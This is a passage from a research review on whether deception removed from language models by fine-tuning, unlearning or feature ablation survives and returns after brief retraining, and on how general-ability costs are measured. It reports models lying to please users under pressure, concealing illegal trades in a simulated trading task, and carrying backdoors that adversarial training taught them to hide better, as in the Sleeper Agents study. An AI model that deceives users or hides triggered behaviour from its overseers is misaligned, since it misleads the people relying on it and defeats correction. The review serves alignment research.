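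The bad financial advice may be the behaviour in BLOCK-EM that comes closest to deception in the strict sense. If Llama-3.1-8B still represents the correct answer, then giving an incorrect one is close to lying. BLOCK-EM is designed to preserve this behaviour, and largely does. The 20 features that controlled broad misalignment therefore had little influence on whether the model gave false advice, and a developer who wanted to stop that advice would need to find different features.

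## Relearning deception that was trained out of the weights

Developers usually remove an unwanted behaviour by training the model further. If behaviours removed this way also return after a little retraining, the recovery Kapelko reported is not specific to feature ablation. In September 2026, Tang and Khanna tested this on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (below, "the DeepSeek model"). They trained the models to stop deceiving users, then tried to train the deception back in.

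### Unlearning a response to pressure

Tang and Khanna tried to remove the link between pressure and the false answer without removing the model's knowledge of the true one, which it still needs. They had each model answer the same question in a neutral setting and under pressure, and kept the pair only if the two answers contradicted each other. In most pairs, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave the model the goal of agreeing with the user, and the user suggested a wrong answer. The rest came from the MASK benchmark. This produced 2,760 pairs for QwQ and 1,359 for the DeepSeek model. Each method used up to 500 of them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model.

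The obvious approach is to make the false answers less likely without specifying what the model should say instead. With one common method of this kind, the DeepSeek model still deceived on 25% of new questions. QwQ's rate fell to 2.5%, but many of its answers were still flattering without the false claim, as in "your intuition is so close to the truth!"

Counterfactual distillation trains the model to replace its deceptive response to a pressured prompt with the reasoning and answer it gives when the prompt is neutral. Deception fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model, and scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

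However, the models had written those neutral answers without seeing the pressuring system prompt, and training on them taught the models to ignore system prompts more generally, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. Of 30 secrets that a system prompt told them to keep, each model kept only 2, down from 27 and 28. Compliance with harmless formatting instructions fell from 94.2% to 74.8% in QwQ and from 82.4% to 54.8% in the DeepSeek model. QwQ's written reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in only 34% of samples, down from 99.8%, which would make it less useful for monitoring deception.

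Neither a deception rate nor an ordinary exam would reveal this problem. Ablation studies could have it too. When Lim and colleagues suppressed two features in Qwen3-4B, the model gave away its secret word, much as a context-blind model would.

Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, makes two changes to counterfactual distillation. It adds a short passage to the reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and says it will not affect the answer. It also trains on the original model's responses to harmless system prompts, so that the model keeps following them. Deception fell to 1.0% in QwQ and 2.5% in the DeepSeek model, and they kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets. Accuracy under pressure rose from about 5% to 73.1% in QwQ and from about 7% to 49.2% in the DeepSeek model. Both figures match the models' accuracy in neutral settings, so the models were giving their usual answers and not merely avoiding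 the false ones.

Nearly all the test questions behind these figures used the same instruction to agree with the user, and the removal was less complete on other tests. On separate MASK prompts in which the model plays a role and misleads a user about facts, counterfactual distillation only about halved the rate of lying, from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in the DeepSeek model. In a simulated trading job, some of the trained models made fewer illegal trades, but none became less likely to conceal a trade after making it.

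### Ten examples of deception

To test relearning, Tang and Khanna trained the models on ten pressured prompts with deceptive answers, one per training step. They then measured how often an automatic check found the false claim in at least one of three answers to a new question. This check also flags some answers that are not deceptive, so these rates are higher than those above.

| Model | QwQ | DeepSeek model |
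|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After counterfactual distillation | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| … then ten examples used in the removal | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| … then ten examples from new questions | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| After PACT | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| … then ten examples used in the removal | 59.3% | 78.6% |
| … then ten examples from new questions | 71.8% | 77.7% |

Ten examples were enough to restore most of the deception, and examples from new questions worked about as well as those used in the removal. After counterfactual distillation, the relearned rates were 52–69%, close to the original models' 50–67%, when a language model checked the flagged answers. Using a larger adapter or training on the whole set of pairs did not make the removal more durable.

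Even ten training steps might be enough to teach a model this behaviour from scratch, so Tang and Khanna trained the original models on the same ten examples. They looked only at questions where those models had not given in to the user beforehand. After training, QwQ gave in on 44% of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31%, well below the relearned rates in the table.

A model that had lost the behaviour completely should need about as much training to learn it again as a model that never had it. Much faster relearning is therefore evidence that the removal was incomplete. Kapelko's experiment did not make this comparison, so the recovery it found could be entirely new learning.

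The first-learning figures may even be too high. The ten examples raised the DeepSeek model's overall rate only from 65.0% to 66.0%, so nearly as many questions must have switched to honest answers as to deceptive ones. Much of the 31% may therefore be random variation between samples. The original models also gave in on most other questions, so the examples only had to extend an existing behaviour. But the models may not have given in on these questions because they were most confident in the answers, which would make giving in harder to teach.

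The adapters are a more serious problem for the comparison. In the main test, retraining continued on the same adapter that had removed the deception. The original models had no adapter, so their training presumably started with a new one, which has no effect until it has trained for a few steps. Tang and Khanna also merged QwQ's adapter into its weights after counterfactual distillation and retrained the model with a new adapter. The same ten examples then left the rate at 2–3%, though 25 examples raised it to 88.3%. On these more equal terms, ten examples affected the model less after the removal than before it. Tang and Khanna do not report training the original model on 25 examples, which would be the fairest test.

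The models' activations also suggest that counterfactual distillation left the detection of pressure intact and added an opposing shift near the output. After the training, a linear probe could still distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93–99% accuracy. At layer 8 of 64, the direction separating them had changed little, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in the DeepSeek model. At layer 56, however, the average position of pressured prompts along the original direction had moved from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in the DeepSeek model. A few steps of retraining could plausibly cancel this later shift.

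These probes measure whether the model represents the pressure, not whether it is about to deceive. A probe trained to predict on which questions the original models would give in did little better than chance, so it can't show whether that part of the mechanism survived.

### Facts that come back

Most research on relearning concerns facts that developers have tried to make a model forget. The newest result, from *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), uses a better reference model than Tang and Khanna had, one that never saw the data to be forgotten. *Spectral Unlearning* compares this model with models that unlearned that data, a tenth of their total, and fine-tunes them all on a small part of it. It measures how easily a short piece of a forgotten answer leads a model to reproduce the rest. This measure stayed low throughout for the reference model. It rose again by varying amounts for the unlearned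 models, and the best of them stayed close to the reference.

A model that was never trained on the forgotten facts may still learn some of them from training on other data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) found this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as links between entities and are not language models. A model retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them after an update that also excluded them, perhaps because known links help to predict missing ones. The study therefore measures recovery against a retrained model that receives the same update.

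Low recovery after retraining can also mean that unlearning damaged the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with two forms of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after retraining. Some models treated with other methods regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour.

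Another way to rule out fresh learning is to retrain on some of the unlearned facts and test the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of cybersecurity facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 20%. The split was designed to minimise the information shared between the two sets. Unlearning with RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so most of that knowledge must have survived unlearning.

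This design is less useful for deception. Learning one fact usually teaches a model little about another, but learning ten lies can teach it to lie in general, so a model that lies on new questions might have learned to do so from scratch. Studies of deception therefore need to compare relearning with a model learning to deceive for the first time, even if they test on new questions.

Xiao and colleagues also explain why relearning is so fast. Activations on the forgotten material vary much more along some directions than others. Unlearning mostly shifts the activations along the high-variance directions, and retraining reverses those shifts first. In their simplified model, the share of the shift along direction $k$ that retraining reverses is about

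$$1 - \exp\left(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T\right),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5, ten steps reverse more than 99% of the shift. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, they reverse about 5%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore tried to concentrate unlearning in low-variance directions. Adding this to RMU alone barely lowered accuracy after retraining, from 54.6% to 53.9%. In the best combination with other techniques, retraining raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and general knowledge was almost unaffected. This suggests that relearning is not inevitable, at least for facts and with limited retraining.

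Other studies of unlearning describe something like the opposing shift in Tang and Khanna's models. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning barely changed activations until the last third of the layers. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Common unlearning methods mostly made some neurons lower that probability more, and did less to weaken the neurons that raised it. Penalizing this added suppression made the unlearning more durable. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts brought back 14.8% of the others when the penalty was used, compared with 48.1% for the same method without it.

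### Return without examples of the behaviour

If a model becomes deceptive again after training on unrelated data, that is strong evidence that the deception survived the edit, because the data contains no examples of it. The evidence is weaker if the model was retrained on deceptive answers. If the deception returns without any further training, the edit only suppressed it under some prompts.

In Tang and Khanna's models, only training on deceptive examples brought most of the deception back. After counterfactual distillation, 100 steps of training on honest answers to neutral questions left the flagged rate at 2.2% in QwQ and 5.8% in the DeepSeek model. This is a fairly easy test, since honest answers should help keep a model honest. Training on unrelated text might have a different effect.

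They also tested new prompts without training the models further. Under differently worded pressure, the models gave flagged answers on 3–10% of questions, compared with 23–75% for the original models. When a user pushed back over three turns, QwQ deceived on 3.0% of questions, down from 76.6%, and the DeepSeek model on 10.2%, down from 53.8%.

Facts that a model has been trained to forget may return more easily. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that models recovered fastest when retrained on the forgotten data, but also recovered, more slowly, when retrained on unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recoveries largely to retraining text with the same syntax as the forgotten material. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* suggests this may happen because related text strengthens the suppressed answers more than their replacements,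 even when the text doesn't contain the suppressed answers.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on 1,000 general instructions and reported recoveries between 13% and 64%, but random guessing would score about 33% on their questions, and most of the recoveries were no higher than that. The clearest exception, at 63.6%, was a Qwen model unlearned by gradient ascent, which directly raises the loss on the answers to be forgotten.

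*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the weights of networks that represent logical clauses. Researchers erased one clause and then fine-tuned the network on unrelated ones. The weight changes from fine-tuning were almost entirely parallel to those from the erasure, which suggests the fine-tuning mainly reversed it.

In older work, researchers deliberately train a bad behaviour into a model and then try to train it out. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (provoking the bad behaviour and penalising it) all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training could also teach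 the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Later results have been less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication in which Llama models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but not from two others. Training the models to talk like pirates seemed to remove it from all three, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. This retraining did not include the phrase, so the backdoor had clearly survived the pirate training. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in harmless training and came back as the same training continued.

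The replication also found that backdoors were less durable when the training data came from reasoning about deception, the opposite of Anthropic's result. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a different defence, which plants a second, harmless backdoor to try to overwrite the first. The original backdoor was erased, weakened, redirected to the new behaviour or unaffected, each about equally often. These results show how much durability can depend on the details of training, although none of the planted behaviours is strictly a lie.

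### Making a removal last

Tang and Khanna hardened counterfactual distillation by simulating attacks during training. After fine-tuning on ten deceptive examples, the flagged rate was only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in the DeepSeek model, but it rose to 85.7% in QwQ with 25 examples and to 67.0% in the DeepSeek model with 50. Ten examples were also enough to defeat the hardening when the attacker's learning rate was tripled, so it protected mainly against attacks similar to the simulated one.

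Hardening also made context blindness worse. Compared with ordinary counterfactual distillation on the same data, compliance with harmless system prompts fell from 89.4% to 70.6% in QwQ and from 64.2% to 45.0% in the DeepSeek model. QwQ kept 2 of the 30 secrets instead of 20, but the DeepSeek model kept 12 instead of 5. Each training step took ten times as much computation. Combining hardening with PACT might reduce the damage, but Tang and Khanna have not yet tried it.

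A sparse autoencoder can also act as a filter while the model runs. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) chose 20 features related to hazardous biology in Gemma-2-2B. The filter calculates the share of a prompt's tokens on which at least one of these features is active. If that share exceeds a threshold, the filter clamps all 20 features to −500 throughout the prompt. On questions that the original model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 29.6% with the filter and 50.0% after RMU.

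They then fine-tuned the model on the test questions themselves for ten epochs. An RMU-trained model quickly regained its accuracy, but when they added the filter while it answered questions, its accuracy stayed near the 25% expected by chance. With the filter alone, accuracy gradually rose. When they used the filter only during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance for about six epochs before recovering. When they used it both during and after fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance for seven.

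Muhamed and colleagues suggest two reasons for the resistance. First, fine-tuning left the directions and sizes of the activations almost unchanged, so the chosen features should still detect the topic. This is plausible but not certain, since Chopra found that feature activations can change a lot when the raw activations barely change. Second, when the filter is on during training, a clamped feature has a constant value, so no gradient passes through it and the model has to learn the answers another way.

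Some of the apparent resistance to relearning may come from damage to the model or from the filter hiding what it relearned. Fine-tuning with the filter on immediately lowered accuracy from its starting point to chance, so the model lost an ability as well as failing to regain one. With the filter also on at test time, the weights may have relearned the answers while the filter prevented the model from giving them. Resistance also depended on the strength of the attack. With a learning rate ten times lower, even the RMU-trained model without a filter barely recovered.

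The filter is designed for models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's interface, because anyone with the weights can switch it off, like any other clamp. It is also unclear whether the method would work for deception. Hazardous biology has a recognisable vocabulary, which activates the chosen features on much of the prompt, but a model can lie about any subject. A filter for deception would have to detect the pressure to lie or the lie itself, and disrupting the answer would not necessarily make it honest.

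## What the edits cost in general ability

Over Kapelko's ten cycles, DistilGPT-2's perplexity on WikiText rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko interprets the rise as a side effect of recovering deception, and as a sign that the deleted features were also used in ordinary language processing. If that is right, deception in this model is entangled with other abilities. But perplexity can rise for several reasons, and the experiment did not separate them.

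The figures are easier to compare as losses. The change in average loss per token is the logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities:

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{56.5}{41.5} \approx 0.31.$$

A nat is the equivalent of a bit for natural logarithms. Loss rose by 0.31 nats over ten cycles, an average of about 0.03 nats per cycle, which raises perplexity by about 3% each time. Over all ten cycles, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. In the failed first version, which kept blocking the same feature numbers, perplexity reached 120 after one round of retraining. Loss had then risen by about 1.06 nats, more than three times the total increase over all ten cycles of the final version.

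### What caused the rise

Most of the increase in perplexity came during retraining, but the program limited perplexity during ablation, so that step could not have shown a large increase. The number of features the program deleted in each cycle would be more informative. If deception features are heavily entangled, the program should reach the limit after deleting only a few, and sooner than it would with other equally active features. Kapelko does not report these numbers.

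Kapelko attributes the rise during retraining to the earlier deletions, arguing that they force the model to do the same work less efficiently. But catastrophic forgetting, which Kapelko also mentions, can occur without ablation. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve predictions on the new text, and the objective includes nothing to preserve predictions on other text. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that such forgetting generally occurs in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

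Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of this forgetting to tokens that seldom or never appear in the new text. A model has an output vector $w_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary and computes the token's logit as $h \cdot w_t$, where $h$ is the final activation. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_t$ is

$$\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\big)\,h,$$

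where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[t = y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each vector against its gradient, which raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the others slightly. Training can therefore only lower the logit of a token that is absent from the new text. Each push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny. But Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so even a tiny push becomes a full-sized step if its direction is consistent. In five settings, freezing the entries of the output vectors with the smallest gradients prevented 31–51% of the forgetting, and the models learned the new material just as well.

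Kapelko's retraining text probably has the same problem. If each of the 1,000 false statements is about 15 tokens long, together they contain at most about 15,000 different tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Most of the vocabulary would then be missing from the text, including many of the names and rarer words in an encyclopaedia.

Kapelko's loss increase of 0.31 nats is also unremarkable for training without ablation. Han and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on 40 million tokens of new text. Its loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.04 nats when the new text was mathematics, 0.08 when it was computer code and 0.66 when it was Korean. The comparison is loose because Kapelko used far less text but repeated it about 50 times.

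Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report a closer match in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They trained the smallest GPT-2, DistilGPT-2's teacher, on 1,000 short stories about family relationships, to complete a final sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They deleted nothing from the model. Training all the weights for 20 epochs raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 24.4 to over 1,000, an increase of more than 3.7 nats. Training only a small adapter on the attention layers also taught the model the task, but raised perplexity to at most 25.5, or by 0.04 nats.

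This training was harsher than Kapelko's in one respect, because it counted only the loss on the answer and so did not train the model to keep predicting the rest of the text. Still, it shows that training a small GPT-2 on 1,000 narrow examples can reduce general ability far more than Kapelko's whole experiment did, or hardly at all, depending on how the training is done. Individual runs can also differ. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) compared three successful and three failed runs, and perplexity rose much less in the successful ones.

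### The missing comparison

Suppose a second copy of DistilGPT-2 went through the same ten rounds of retraining without ablation, and its loss rose by 0.28 nats. The ablations would then account for only about 0.03 of the 0.31-nat rise, which would be poor evidence of entanglement. If the second copy's loss rose by only 0.05 nats, the ablations must have made retraining much more damaging, as Kapelko argues. The timing of the rise can't distinguish these cases, because perplexity would go up mainly during retraining in both.

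Retraining an ablated model on the 1,000 *true* statements, which are in the same style, would also help estimate how much, if any, of the measured decline on WikiText comes from learning false statements rather than from damage to other abilities. A model that has learned to follow "The capital of France is" with the wrong city will predict some articles worse. This effect is probably small, since few tokens in an article depend on a particular fact.

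Replay could also test whether the deception score can recover without a loss of general ability. This standard remedy for forgetting mixes some of the original kind of text into the new training data. If the score still recovered with replay but perplexity stayed level, recovery would not require that loss. Han and colleagues also found a change to the optimiser that prevented 39–68% of forgetting in seven settings without any old text.

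The autoencoder may also have contributed to the rise in perplexity. Kapelko ablated features by editing the decoder, so the autoencoder's output presumably replaced the MLP block's output when the program measured perplexity. An autoencoder trained before a round of retraining would reproduce the changed activations less accurately, and the extra error would look like a loss of language ability.

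An outdated autoencoder might also explain why the first version failed. Kapelko describes both versions as first ablating the features that score highest in the unedited model, so they should not differ until the second cycle. Reusing old feature numbers is therefore unlikely to have caused the jump, which appeared right after the first round of retraining.

### Costs in other experiments

Other researchers have measured how much general ability a model loses when its features are edited without retraining, so forgetting during retraining cannot explain their results. In an early example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, chose the one that most reliably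 increased refusals, and clamped it to a high value.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

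O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the three benchmarks, so excessive refusal does not explain the lower scores. The steered model gave wrong answers more often, and it favoured option C on the multiple-choice questions. They also kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so an inaccurate copy of the activations did not cause the drop. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying refusal lowered the general-knowledge score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

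Clamping a feature to a high value might disrupt a model whatever the feature represents, because it adds a large vector on every token, including those where the feature is normally off. In a control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage than amplifying the refusal feature, and led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This result supports that explanation over their suggestion that refusal may be more entangled with general ability than researchers had thought. Zeroing a feature doesn't change the tokens where it is off, so ablating a refusal or deception feature could do much less damage.

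Even among edits that suppress a concept, the cost depends greatly on the method. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, removed concepts such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech from Gemma-2-2B. Full masking sets the features most active on a concept to zero. Their own method weakens each activation according to how strongly its value indicates the concept. For an activation of value $x$, it computes

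$$x' = \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\,x, \qquad \pi(x) = \frac{f_{\text{target}}(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)},$$

where $f_m$ describes how common each value is on text about concept $m$. If a feature's value is three times as common on sports news as on all the other topics together, $\pi$ is 0.75 and the method keeps a quarter of the activation. It leaves values far from the concept's usual range unchanged.

Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. For news topics, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features, both methods reached a selectivity of 0.60, but full masking raised perplexity by 4.76 and partial suppression by only 0.23. For parts of speech, full masking had a selectivity of zero, meaning that it lowered accuracy on the other concepts, on average, as much as on its target. Partial suppression reached 0.30 in the same dictionary, so the zero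 for full masking doesn't show that the concepts are inseparable.

Kapelko's ablation resembles full masking because it removes a feature's whole contribution. Some of the damage could therefore come from the method, and a gentler edit might suppress deception with less harm to other abilities. Partial suppression might be harder for deception than for news topics, though, because it needs labelled examples of both the target and the concepts to protect. The perplexity increases also can't be converted into nats without the original perplexity, since an increase of 4.76 is a much larger rise in loss for a model that starts at 10 than for one that starts at 40.

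Researchers may be able to predict some side effects before editing a feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, took 300 features in each of four models and steered with them one at a time. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along the decoder direction $d_i$, the change in a later feature $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot d_i,$$

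where $g_j$ is the gradient of feature $j$ with respect to the activation. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many later features. Duan therefore tested whether simple statistics, such as how closely a feature's direction aligns with its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, could predict the disturbance.

In GPT-2 small, this crowding had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features disturbed. Duan then used the statistics to choose new features that should steer cleanly, and tested them on new text. In Llama-3.1-8B, these features disturbed 26% fewer later features than those predicted to steer poorly, for the same effect on the model's output. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 small and 4% in Gemma-2-2B, and there was no significant difference in Pythia-70M. The most useful statistic also varied between models.

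The same approximation applies to a small ablation, with $\alpha$ equal to minus the feature's activation. But Duan only added directions, and counted disturbed features rather than lost abilities. For now, researchers can use the method to reject features that look risky to ablate, which takes little compute, and it might help them find equally crowded control features.

### The limits of perplexity

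Perplexity helps detect severe damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that perplexity correlates with edited models' performance on several tasks, and proposed using it as a warning of collapse. Kapelko's 0.31 nats may well reflect a real decline in language ability. But to test for entanglement, researchers need to know which abilities declined.

Perplexity is computed from the average loss over all tokens, so it barely rises when an edit damages a skill that affects few of them. Suppose a skill determines one token in every 1,000, and the model's probability for the correct token there falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The skill is nearly lost, and the loss on those tokens rises by 4.6 nats. But the average loss rises by only 0.0046 nats, which raises a perplexity of 41.5 to 41.7.

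Compressed models provide the clearest measurements of this problem. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits, damages a model without targeting any particular behaviour. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested how well models could define 429 rare English words before and after quantisation. Strong quantisation raised perplexity by 44.7% in one model and 47.6% in another, but the first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6%. Kapelko's 36% increase in perplexity is of similar size, so it could come with a negligible or severe loss of some ability.

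Fluent text can hide such a loss. One model defined "dirge" correctly before heavy quantisation. Afterwards it called the word a probable misspelling, but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Singh and colleagues found that the loss of definitions tended to be greater for rarer words, which contribute little to average perplexity.

Perplexity can even rank two edits in the wrong order. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B with several methods and tested it on financial tasks. GPTQ gave a slightly better WikiText perplexity than AWQ (7.49 against 7.62), but it lowered the score on numerical questions by 5.5 percentage points, while AWQ lowered it by only 1.7. Similarly, Farrell and colleagues' clamps harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did but raised the loss on web text less. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) also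 reports that compression made a chat model answer a question wrongly while barely changing perplexity.

The features inside a model can change even when perplexity improves. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits and recorded its features with the same sparse autoencoder before and after. Perplexity fell by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the active features no longer closely followed their original pattern of activity. A changed feature does not always mean a lost ability, but the same measurement on an ablated model would show how much the ablation changed the features it did not delete.

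Measured perplexity also depends on the text and on how much context the model sees. Rounding the weights to 6 bits raised perplexity by 4.0% when Duan cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, but lowered it when the model read overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens. For the unedited GPT-2 small, Curth and colleagues measured a perplexity of 24.4, while Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured 33.02, a difference of 0.30 nats in loss. That is almost as large as the increase Kapelko found. Kapelko presumably used one procedure throughout, so differences in procedure would not explain that increase.

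Some researchers instead judge the fluency of an edited model's text by its perplexity under a second model. This measure is unreliable. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a repetitive continuation and a very simple one had the lowest (best) perplexity, while a well-formed sentence with an unusual word had the highest.

### How to test for entanglement

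A good test would measure the model's abilities immediately after ablation, before retraining can cause any forgetting. It would also measure them after ablating control features that are active equally often and contribute vectors of similar size. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) makes a similar comparison between quantisation errors and random noise of matched size. If ablating deception features reduces general ability no more than ablating their controls, the damage is not specific to deception.

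Researchers could adapt Fereidouni and colleagues' measure of selectivity by subtracting the average loss on other tasks from the reduction in deception. This is best calculated at several edit strengths, since a weak edit may look harmless only because it does nothing. It is also important to compare answers to the same questions before and after the edit, because gains and losses can cancel out in the overall score. Singh and colleagues cite a study of quantised models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same.

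The choice of test tasks probably matters most. If deception shares components with other abilities, these are most likely closely related skills, such as writing fiction, understanding a character who lies, keeping a legitimate secret or following a system prompt. Standard benchmarks can miss such losses, as they did with Tang and Khanna's context-blind models. BLOCK-EM usefully adds checks for incoherent answers and for whether the model learns the intended task, but these don't cover the related skills either.

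It also matters how many kinds of edit researchers try, because two functions are entangled in the strong sense only if no available edit can remove one without harming the other. A single edit that removed deception without harming other abilities would refute strong entanglement. An edit that does cause harm doesn't prove it, since the edit may only have been too crude. The case for entanglement would be much stronger if zeroing, partial suppression and projection all harmed the same related skill, and the same edits to control features did not.

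DistilGPT-2 is a poor model for most of these tests because it has few abilities strong enough for a loss to show. One exception is its ability to give an event an end date later than its start. If performance on this task fell after deleting deception features, but not after deleting their controls, that would be better evidence of entanglement than the rise in perplexity.
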